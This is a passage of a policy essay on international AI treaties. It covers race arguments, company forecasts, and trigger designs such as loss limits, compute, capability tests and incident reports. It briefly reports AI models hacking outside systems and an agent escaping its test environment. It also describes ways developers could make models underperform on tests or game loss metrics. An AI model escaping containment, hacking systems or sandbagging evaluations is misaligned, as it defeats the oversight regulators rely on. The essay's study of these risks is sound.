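More than 30 countries and international organisations backed the report. The United States, which had backed the first edition in January 2025, did not back this one, but it made no public scientific objection. Governments do not have to approve the report line by line, as they do the climate panel's summaries, so a doubtful government cannot weaken the wording. It can only withhold its support, which has almost no consequences for it. Without a stated reason, it is unclear whether American officials disputed the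 findings or wanted to avoid another international project.

The panel's annual schedule may matter more than the American vote. In under three months, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast from an even chance of advanced AI before 2029 to a likely arrival in 2027. A report that governments discuss each July could be badly out of date by the autumn.

Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that international agreements on AI cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk. This seems too strong, since governments signed the ozone treaty while forecasts still differed. But Chatham House is right that governments depend on AI companies for much of the evidence, and that this lets each side distrust what the other cites.

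### "Too far off" and "too close to stop"

Governments can argue against an AI rule by saying that advanced AI is far away, so they can wait, or that it is very near, so a country that slows down may lose to a rival that does not. A government that moves from the first argument to the second never reaches a point at which it would accept a rule. In much the same way, Russia's 2018 paper on autonomous weapons left no point at which a rule would be acceptable.

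In September 2026, President Trump disputed warnings about AI and appealed to competition within a few sentences. The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that Trump replied that people were "bringing up things that won't happen" and added that "whoever wins AI wins", though he accepted that some guardrails were possible. According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), two weeks later he compared the warnings to the "hoaxes" of global warming and Russian collusion, and said that the people behind them wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

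A person can believe, without strict contradiction, that AI will decide which country dominates the century and that it will never escape human control. But somebody who thinks AI is that powerful cannot also treat its effects as too small or remote to need rules.

The race argument is at its best against a country slowing down alone. Whether it also works against a joint limit depends on who is ahead. Suppose that winning is worth 10 units and losing is worth nothing. A leader with an 80% chance of winning can expect 8 from the race. If a joint limit would lead to an even split, it is worth 5. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost each country 50. The leader should then accept the limit only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

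(8 − 5) / 50 = 6 percentage points.

The trailing country can expect a payoff of only 2 from the race, so it should prefer the limit even if it sees no danger. Only the leader's choice therefore depends on the disputed forecast. This gives the leading government a reason to hope that the danger is small and the trailing government a reason to exaggerate it.

The leader would also give up nothing by accepting a limit that preserved its advantage instead of producing an even split. If the follower could cheat, the leader might lose much more than 3. So a leader that sincerely fears a rival should be interested in terms that bind both sides and in ways to check compliance. Trump was not interested in either. He told reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", and on 29 September he said that governing AI with President Xi Jinping would hurt American companies, according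 to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

That answer makes the American position easier to classify as open opposition to a rule. Trump doubts the danger, but he has also said he wants to keep the lead, and would presumably still want to if his doubts were answered. No public evidence shows that he privately believes the forecasts he dismisses.

Abiri challenges the race argument's assumptions that a lead lasts, that rules noticeably slow a country down, and that speed makes it safer. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a few months' lead seems too small a benefit to justify giving up safeguards. Lifland and colleagues add that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher. The counterargument is that a short lead could be decisive if AI research begins to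 accelerate itself. If progress becomes four times as fast, a six-month lead would be equivalent to a two-year lead at the earlier pace. The race argument is therefore strongest under the same forecasts in which the technology is most dangerous.

### China's warnings

China's arguments about international rules for AI have concerned sovereignty and access to technology. It has said little about when advanced AI might arrive, and has rarely argued that AI is too immature for such rules. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called on countries to respect one another's sovereignty and opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies, an obvious complaint about American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

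By November 2026, China's official language about the danger of advanced AI had become much stronger. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thought no outlet that authoritative had used stronger language on the subject.

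The essay makes it harder for Chinese officials to call the danger imaginary later, but it does not show what they would accept. China is behind, so it could gain from a joint limit even if its leaders thought the risk was negligible, and publishing a warning takes little effort. Inspections would be a better test. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its training processes or to the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how they behave. China could have honest reasons for refusing, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. American companies guard their weights for the same reason, and neither government has had to answer a detailed proposal for inspections that protect such secrets.

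### What companies forecast and what they ask for

Historians needed Exxon's internal papers to compare its forecasts with its advertisements. AI companies announce their forecasts publicly, so the comparison is easier, and for most of them it shows less of a contradiction than it did for Exxon.

OpenAI and Google can be criticised for invoking an international race to resist rules, but not for telling governments that advanced AI was remote while telling investors that it was close. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Two months later, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri records. Both statements treat powerful AI as near. Google told the White House that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition, and in October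 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, put AGI two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

Mistral's lobbying on the AI Act was consistent with its doubts about advanced AI. Cédric O, a co-founder and former French minister, warned in 2023 that the Act "could kill Mistral" if it cost too much to comply with. Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI. A company that does not expect superhuman AI has no reason to want rules against it, though Mistral also had an obvious commercial interest in lighter regulation.

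Meta is the hardest case. In October 2023 its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* that debate about existential risk was very premature until somebody could design a system that learned as well as a cat. On 18 July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and that some measures went beyond the AI Act. It did not use LeCun's argument, and could not credibly have done so after Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced twelve days later that superintelligence was "now in sight". LeCun left that year to start a company based on a different approach to AI, which is strong evidence that he believed what he had said. He and Zuckerberg seem to have disagreed about how close advanced AI was.

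Companies may exaggerate their published forecasts beyond what they privately believe, because promising AGI soon attracts investors and staff. Basu (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's draft share prospectus described a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers have reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, but the company could hardly then tell a regulator that the danger was fanciful. Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies considered the companies' calls for a slowdown overblown or self-serving. The leading firms would keep their lead if everyone slowed down together, so outsiders have some reason to discount their alarm as well as their reassurance.

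The most damaging report so far concerns safety warnings, not forecasts. According to Basu, the *New York Times* found that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If OpenAI had assured governments in that period that such behaviour was hypothetical, this would be the first sign of bad faith, but Basu reports no such assurance.

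The incident also weakens the wider argument that the risks of advanced AI are hypothetical. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on advanced AI complained that it dealt with hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms that had already happened, such as deepfakes and discrimination. This was a fair point about priorities, but people use "hypothetical" to mean both that something has never happened and that it is unlikely to happen, and something that has never happened may still be likely. Once models had broken into other organisations' computers, critics could no longer call a loss of control hypothetical, though they could still describe extinction that way.

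On the day that story appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The page-long text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, and mentions possible future laws. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Self-regulation can postpone law even when nobody disputes the danger, because a government can ask for time to see whether it works.

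In Europe, companies won more time mainly with practical arguments. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. That November the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Its main reason was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, which was true and did not depend on any forecast of AI's abilities.

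The lobbying behind such requests was considerable. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025, according to figures cited by Chatham House. Companies also supply many of the experts who write technical standards, which gives them some influence over how quickly the standards appear. They could use this influence to stall, but no clear evidence has emerged that they did. The proposal left in force the separate duties on makers of general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025 and are the most relevant to the forecasts for 2027.

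### What counts as superintelligence

A dispute over terms could still delay talks on AI, as it did talks on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A mathematician might regard a model that proves difficult theorems but fails Epoch's ordinary tasks as AGI, while an employer might not. People could also disagree about whether to measure "most" work by jobs, hours or wages. If half of all jobs were automated but those jobs paid a third of all wages, two honest economists could disagree about how much work had been automated.

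The AI Futures Project's milestones avoid some of this because they are defined by what a company would choose to do. They are useful for forecasting but awkward for a treaty, because only the company knows whether it would rather keep its researchers or its AI, and it could deny having reached that point. The Bletchley declaration instead used "frontier AI" for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. That definition never goes out of date, but it doesn't specify what level of capability is too high, so governments can agree on it without agreeing on any danger.

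"Superintelligence" usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. In September 2026 Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage and asked Congress to put the new term into law. The same day, he launched America.gov, a website that uses AI to help people find federal services. Because the order's terminology makes that AI "super intelligence", an American official could truthfully object that a proposed ban on superintelligence would close the website.

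The order looks like promotion, and nothing suggests that it was meant to confuse negotiators. Other governments can work around it if they define a rule's scope by what a system can do, regardless of its name, though this took them twelve years for autonomous weapons.

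## Designing AI agreements that survive disputed forecasts

Governments that disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it arrives. They can make conditional commitments, which take effect only if an agreed trigger, either an event or a test result, occurs. These commitments are useful when forecasts are disputed because a government that thinks the trigger is unlikely should also expect little burden from agreeing to them.

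Suppose an agreement requires a six-month halt to training the most capable models if a trigger is met, and each country would lose 100 units from the halt. A government that puts the chance of the trigger at 5% expects to lose 5 units. One that puts it at 60% expects to lose 60, but it also expects the halt to prevent a greater harm. With an immediate halt, the first government would lose the full 100 units over a danger it considers remote.

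Other governments can learn something from a sceptical government's refusal to join. Suppose the sceptic would lose 100 units if the agreement's trigger were met, and it says the chance of that is 5%. Its expected loss from joining is then 5 units. If other governments offer it something worth 10 units to join, such as their own promises to stop, and it believes its own forecast, it gains 5 by accepting. If it declines, and the expected loss is its only reason, it must think the chance is above 10%.

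In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, or by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the richer developing countries contributed adequately. It never moved to 30%. Nobody had put numbers on "comparable" or "adequately", so the EU could decide for itself whether others had done enough, much as DuPont could decide whether the condition on its pledge to stop making CFCs had been met. In Seoul in 2024, AI companies made similar promises to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them.

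### Innocent reasons to refuse

A sincere sceptic may fear a false alarm more than the danger. If it expects the test to go off wrongly 20% of the time when there is no danger, the promise costs it

5 + (0.95 × 0.20 × 100) = 24.

The offer of 10 is then too small. Negotiators can fix this by making the halt easy to reverse. If a second test would end a false alarm after a loss of only 10 units, the expected loss falls to 6.9, and a sincere sceptic should accept the offer.

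Guarding too well against false alarms leads to missing real emergencies or responding to them late. In 2017 the World Bank sold pandemic bonds that would transfer investors' money to poor countries if an outbreak reached set thresholds for deaths and spread. The terms protected investors by requiring at least 12 weeks of data. An Ebola epidemic in Congo killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds didn't pay out because too few people died in a second country. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, after the virus had reached most of the world.

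Inspections are another honest reason to refuse. Inspectors have to watch for the trigger from the first day, so a country risks exposing secrets even if the trigger never occurs. If it values those secrets at 12 units, it should turn down an offer worth 10, even if it thinks the danger is imaginary. A government may also fear that one promise will lead to demands for stricter ones, which an expiry date would partly address. Or it may distrust the people who decide whether the trigger has occurred, particularly if a rival appoints them.

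These reasons make a refusal weaker evidence of bad faith, but negotiators can make it stronger evidence by offering terms that remove the reasons. Suppose half of the doubting governments are sincere and half are acting in bad faith, and that 30% of the sincere ones and 80% of the others would refuse. About 73% of refusals then come from governments acting in bad faith. If better terms reduce the refusal rate among sincere governments to 10% and the others still refuse at the same rate, the figure rises to 89%. Negotiators therefore have reason to answer an objection even if it looks like a pretext.

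Other governments learn less about a signatory's real forecast from its acceptance of a conditional agreement if it can block the finding that the trigger has been met. A government that privately puts the chance of the trigger at 60%, but expects to block the finding nine times out of ten, sees only a 6% chance that its obligations will take effect. It can sign as readily as a government that sincerely doubts the forecast, so the choice of trigger, and of who declares it, matters more than the number of signatures.

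### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's leaders have long favoured rules that apply only above a certain level of capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, warning in 2023 against applying similar rules to technology "far below this bar", but they did not say how to measure that level of capability.

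On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts unseen text, and on other measurements. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also agree on ways to check one another's safety claims. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman turned this into two principles. Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where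 the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Companies could agree to limit how low a model's loss can go, even if they disagree about when they will reach that limit. Suppose they set the limit 0.03 below the best current model's loss (loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better). A developer would reach it in about ten weeks at the pace METR calculated for OpenAI since February 2026, or in 16 months at the slower pace of earlier years. Someone who thinks the recent acceleration is a one-off can sign the same text as someone who expects an intelligence explosion, because they disagree only about when the limit will start to constrain developers.

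On 4 December Kaplan, of Anthropic, welcomed the proposal but saw three problems with a limit on loss.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index while o3 scored 149. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply, points out that the limit would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The exact gaps are uncertain because the index is Anthropic's own and the models were not all tested with the same settings.

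Companies could also easily cheat by making a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the crude example of a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives Z a probability of zero. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives each piece of the test text, so a single Z would make the loss infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but smaller distortions are harder to spot. If a model gave one piece of text in every hundred a probability a thousand times too low, its loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07. At OpenAI's recent pace, that would hide more than five months of progress.

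Kaplan's third concern was that a limit on early training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways their makers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and that progress could jump if somebody stole those methods or the limit ended. They still favour the proposal as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary limit gains time and companies could add further measures later. Kaplan suggested three: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed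 Limit*, would also give monitoring and AI's share of development work at least as much weight as the usual performance measures.

Each company has a commercial interest in which measure the others adopt, because a limit on one kind of training favours companies that are better at another. But Kaplan objected as a sincere critic would be expected to, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and proposing additions without asking anyone to wait for more study.

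### Other possible triggers

| Trigger | When it can take effect | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Inspectors can count chips and running time | Goes out of date as methods improve |
| Pretraining loss | During training | Gives a single number that follows much of the progress | Misses later training and is easy to distort |
| Capability test | After training, before release | Closest to the actual danger | Noisy, and depends on skilled testers |
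| Incident report | After something has gone wrong | Hard to dismiss as hypothetical | Late, and discourages honesty |

Compute, the number of calculations used in training, is the nearest equivalent to tonnes of CFCs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a Californian law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the abilities of a model that took 10²⁶ operations can be matched two years later with an eighth as many. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had warned that lawmakers were relying on training runs to keep growing just as companies were finding other ways to improve their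 models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering.

Regulators could instead limit how much of its compute a company uses to make its models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how much compute they use for serving customers, safety research and making models more capable, and that an independent auditor check the figures. They roughly estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. However, an auditor could verify a company's total compute more easily than what the compute was used for, because the same experiment may help with both safety and capability.

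Capability tests avoid these problems by measuring what a finished model can do. American officials already run some, and in 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. But test scores vary by chance. Suppose a treaty applies to any model that completes at least 50 of 100 tasks. A model that succeeds 55% of the time still has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50. If its developer can run three separate tests and report the lowest score, the chance rises to 35%. A model may also do worse than it could because the testers prompted it badly. An agreement therefore has to settle in advance who runs the test and how many times.

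Incidents are harder to dispute than forecasts. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a company can act on an incident, but the competitive disadvantage might lead another company to conceal one. Governments therefore have to punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself. They also need to agree on reporting rules before a disaster. The Soviet Union did not promptly tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and the convention that requires early notification of nuclear accidents dates from that September.

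Requiring two tests to agree before restrictions begin reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. If two independent tests each give a false alarm 20% of the time, both will do so only 4% of the time. But if each misses a real danger 20% of the time, at least one will miss it, and so prevent the restrictions, 36% of the time. A sensible compromise is to let one positive test start a short pause and require a second for more disruptive measures.

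### The burden of proof

A developer and an evaluator will sometimes disagree about whether a model has crossed a limit, so the agreement has to specify which rules apply until the dispute is settled. If the developer can keep training during an appeal, even a hopeless appeal gains it time. Requiring the developer to stop gives it a reason to produce evidence quickly, but also gives a rival government a reason to prolong the case. A pause that ends on a fixed date unless the evaluators vote to renew it limits both kinds of abuse.

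Altman and Brockman's second principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug laws do on companies that want to sell a new medicine. The objection is that nobody can prove a model will never cause harm, so a burden of proof without a standard amounts to a ban. Negotiators can answer this by listing what evidence would be enough, such as a monitor that catches a stated share of planted misbehaviour. They would then be asking regulators what finding would satisfy them, the same question that exposes a sceptic who is stalling.

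The parties also need an evaluator they both trust. President Trump's planned ten-person board, reported by The Straits Times, might check American companies, but China would have little reason to accept its findings.

AI researchers have debated the burden of proof for regulation under the name "evidence-based AI policy". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is indispensable but warn that a high standard of proof for regulation leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. Companies hold much of the relevant information, so the amount of published evidence partly reflects what they choose to release. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and they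 list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of models, incident reports, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should rely on credible evidence and also help to generate it. They recommend testing before release, more openness about safety practices, monitoring for harm afterwards and legal protection for independent researchers. The argument for this approach is that a rule based on guesswork can burden harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, as the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of intrusion software did.

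Both sides want governments to require testing and disclosure now. They differ in how much weight they give to the danger of acting on poor evidence and the danger of demanding too much evidence before acting. A treaty can partly avoid this disagreement by separating reporting rules from a halt to training. Reporting rules are worthwhile if the probability of harm times its size exceeds their cost (p × H > C). Because they cost little, they pass this test even for a government that thinks the danger improbable. A halt to training costs much more and can reasonably wait for a trigger, provided that the reporting rules already apply.

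### Definitions with an annex

Governments can put a broad working definition in the main text of a treaty and the technical details in an annex that is easier to change. For example, the main text of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, while an annex lists particular chemicals for declaration and inspection. The nerve agent used to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on the list, but using it was still illegal. The parties added its chemical family in November 2019, and the change took effect the following June.

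The convention also prevents a single party from blocking a technical change to an annex. If the executive council recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, it takes effect. If a party objects, all the parties decide, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus.

The main text of an AI treaty could cover any model able to carry out AI research with little human help, and the annex could set the current tests and compute figures. A company could not then escape the treaty by finding a training method that uses less compute. But governments would be accepting obligations they had not yet seen, and legislatures may refuse to ratify a treaty that foreign officials can extend. That risk would be smaller if the annex covered only how parties measure a capability and the main text set out what they must do about it.

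### Panels that answer a narrow question

A scientific assessment panel can publish sooner and in plainer words if governments do not approve its text, but governments can then ignore its findings more easily. A treaty panel could make its findings harder to ignore by answering a narrow question on a fixed date, such as whether any model has reached the level in the annex. In the threshold games, narrowing the range of possible danger points did not affect cooperation until the range became small. Another general survey of AI risks might likewise change nothing, whereas a yes-or-no answer would start a measure that governments had already accepted. Members who disagreed could publish their reasons without delaying the answer. Governments would probably then argue about who sits on the panel, so the treaty should also provide for appointments by vote.

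### Publishing and scoring developers' forecasts

AI developers could file their internal forecasts with an auditor, who would publish them after a delay and score them. Outsiders could then compare the forecasts with the developers' public statements within months. Historians took about 35 years to compare Exxon's internal forecasts with its advertisements.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a company privately thinks there is a 60% chance that its models will automate a certain kind of research within a year. If it files 60%, it can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it files 5% to reassure regulators, it can expect 0.54. A company gets its best expected score by filing its true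 estimate, but it might accept a worse score in exchange for a year without regulation.

A single outcome proves little about a forecaster's accuracy, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. If a company gave a 5% chance to each of 20 events and eight occurred, bad luck would be a poor explanation unless one surprise had caused several of them. Governments could file forecasts too, and a government that had repeatedly underestimated AI would find it harder to block a rule by citing its latest estimate.

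Companies will object that publishing their forecasts helps competitors. Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI's loss figures give rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand", but Pachocki published them anyway because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, and within twelve days of Pachocki's essay it had done so. One company's disclosure can make it easier for others to follow, even before any law requires it.

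A more serious difficulty is that staff may stop writing down candid forecasts once they know an auditor will read them. Auditors could compare a company's filings with its decisions that are expensive to fake. If a company told governments that automated research was far off but had reserved a third of next year's compute for it, Larsen and Dean's disclosures would show the mismatch.

### Voting

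Majority voting would stop the most sceptical government from blocking every decision. But the ozone treaty's safeguard for its largest users, requiring each majority to represent a minimum share of consumption, would work badly for AI because so few countries dominate it. Suppose the United States has 70% of the world's advanced computing power and China has 15%. If a decision needed the support of countries with half of that power, the United States could still block it alone.

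Since 1995, World Trade Organization members have automatically adopted a panel's ruling on a trade dispute unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Under a similar rule for AI, governments could negotiate a treaty by consensus, but no single government could block a finding that the treaty's trigger had occurred.

From 2017, the United States got around the WTO's rule by blocking the appointment of new judges to the appeals body, which still required consensus among members. American officials complained that the body's judges had exceeded their powers. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. A government that loses a ruling can now prevent its adoption indefinitely by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear.

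The main objection to voting is that a powerful country may leave if it loses, or never join. Governments could reduce this risk by voting only on factual findings and changes to annexes, and still requiring each country's consent for any new kind of obligation.

### Leaving a blocked forum

If one or two governments prevent agreement in a forum, the others can move elsewhere. In May 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including for mines in Korea, and withdrew when others refused. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty.

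Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs called submunitions. After the CCW failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in November 2006, Norway invited governments to Oslo, and they adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The ban exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has devices that destroy or deactivate it if it fails. The negotiators banned the weapons most likely to leave unexploded bombs over a wide area but kept some modern ones legal.

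Governments can also keep a treaty's text and change only the rule for adopting it. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to three.

China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Members of the landmine treaty have still destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties worldwide fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. Clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed to that fall. The bans influenced some outsiders too. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate.

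The influence of the treaties banning cluster munitions and landmines weakened when countries felt threatened. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. By February 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all left the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined it.

An AI treaty without the leading powers would be harder to make work than the landmine ban, because dozens of countries had landmines to give up, while companies in two countries build nearly all frontier AI. Suppose the treaty could prevent only a tenth of the harm, with H at 50 and C at 1, as in the first inequality. A government that puts p at 40% expects a benefit of 2, which is more than C, so it should join. One that puts p at 5% expects only 0.25, so it should not. The treaty would mostly attract governments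 that already believed the forecast.

Members of an AI treaty could have some leverage over leading powers that don't join. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply essential machines, materials and memory for advanced chips, and the EU is a large market for AI services. If they restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, as the ozone treaty's members did, staying out would become expensive. But most of these governments depend on the United States for their defence, so they would be reluctant to do so. They could more easily agree on common tests and incident reports, which the leading powers could adopt later.

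### A sample clause and ways to stall it

The following clause combines a conditional commitment with an annex, a panel and voting:

1. If the panel finds that a model has reached a level listed in Annex A, each party shall stop its developers from training more capable models for 90 days.
2. The panel shall decide by a two-thirds vote within 30 days of a request from any three parties. If a developer refuses the access described in Annex B, the panel shall treat the level as reached.
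3. The panel may renew the halt by a new vote for 90 days at a time. It shall end the halt once developers have supplied the evidence listed in Annex C.
4. A party may appeal, but the halt continues during the appeal.
5. The parties may change the annexes by consensus or, after 60 days without it, by a two-thirds vote.

A government that wants its companies to keep training AI regardless of what the panel finds could start stalling before the treaty exists, by arguing that nobody understands AI well enough to choose the levels in Annex A. Other governments could respond by proposing provisional levels and a review after a year. If the first government then asked for another study before accepting even provisional levels, the others could ask what result would satisfy it.

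A country that wants to delay regulation could sign the treaty but not ratify it. If the treaty required that country's ratification, it would not take effect for anyone. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, and some of them have not ratified it. Dropping the requirement would let the other countries begin, but companies in the missing country could keep training AI models while their competitors stopped. Few governments with large AI companies would accept that for long.

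The panel would be the government's easiest target inside the treaty. The clause does not specify who appoints its members, so the government could object to each candidate until too few members remained to form a two-thirds majority, much as the United States blocked appointments of WTO judges. The drafters could let the UN Secretary-General fill any seat left empty for 30 days. The government might then withhold its share of the budget, and only a reserve fund or contributions from other parties would cover the shortfall.

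Suppose the panel survives and three parties request a finding. The developer can agree to access in principle while its government takes six weeks to approve the inspectors' visas, and then insist that they use a secure room that is not ready. The 30 days run out without enough evidence for a finding, even though nobody has refused access. The drafters can close this gap by treating access as refused if inspectors have not started work within ten days of asking. But an innocent developer could also miss that deadline, so a sincere government would have some reason to oppose the rule.

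The developer could also distort the result by training the model to do badly on the published tests, or by stopping just below the level in Annex A and adding the missing ability after the inspectors leave. Secret test questions and repeat visits would help. A required waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop stronger AI, similar to one that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed, would also help by giving inspectors time to find what the first test missed.

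The hardest evasion to prevent would be a government's claim that its model is military. Governments already excluded military AI from the UN's scientific panel, and no major power is likely to let foreign inspectors into a classified laboratory. If the treaty exempts military models, a government can move its most advanced training into a defence programme, but if it covers them, the countries that matter most may refuse to join. Monitoring large groups of chips from outside, through power use and purchase records, might reveal a big training run but not what the model could do.

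As a last resort, the government could withdraw. If the agreement required a year's notice, the halt would stay in force for that year, and the government's partners could make their own restraint conditional on its staying. The government would also have to reject the rule openly and could not claim to be waiting for better evidence.
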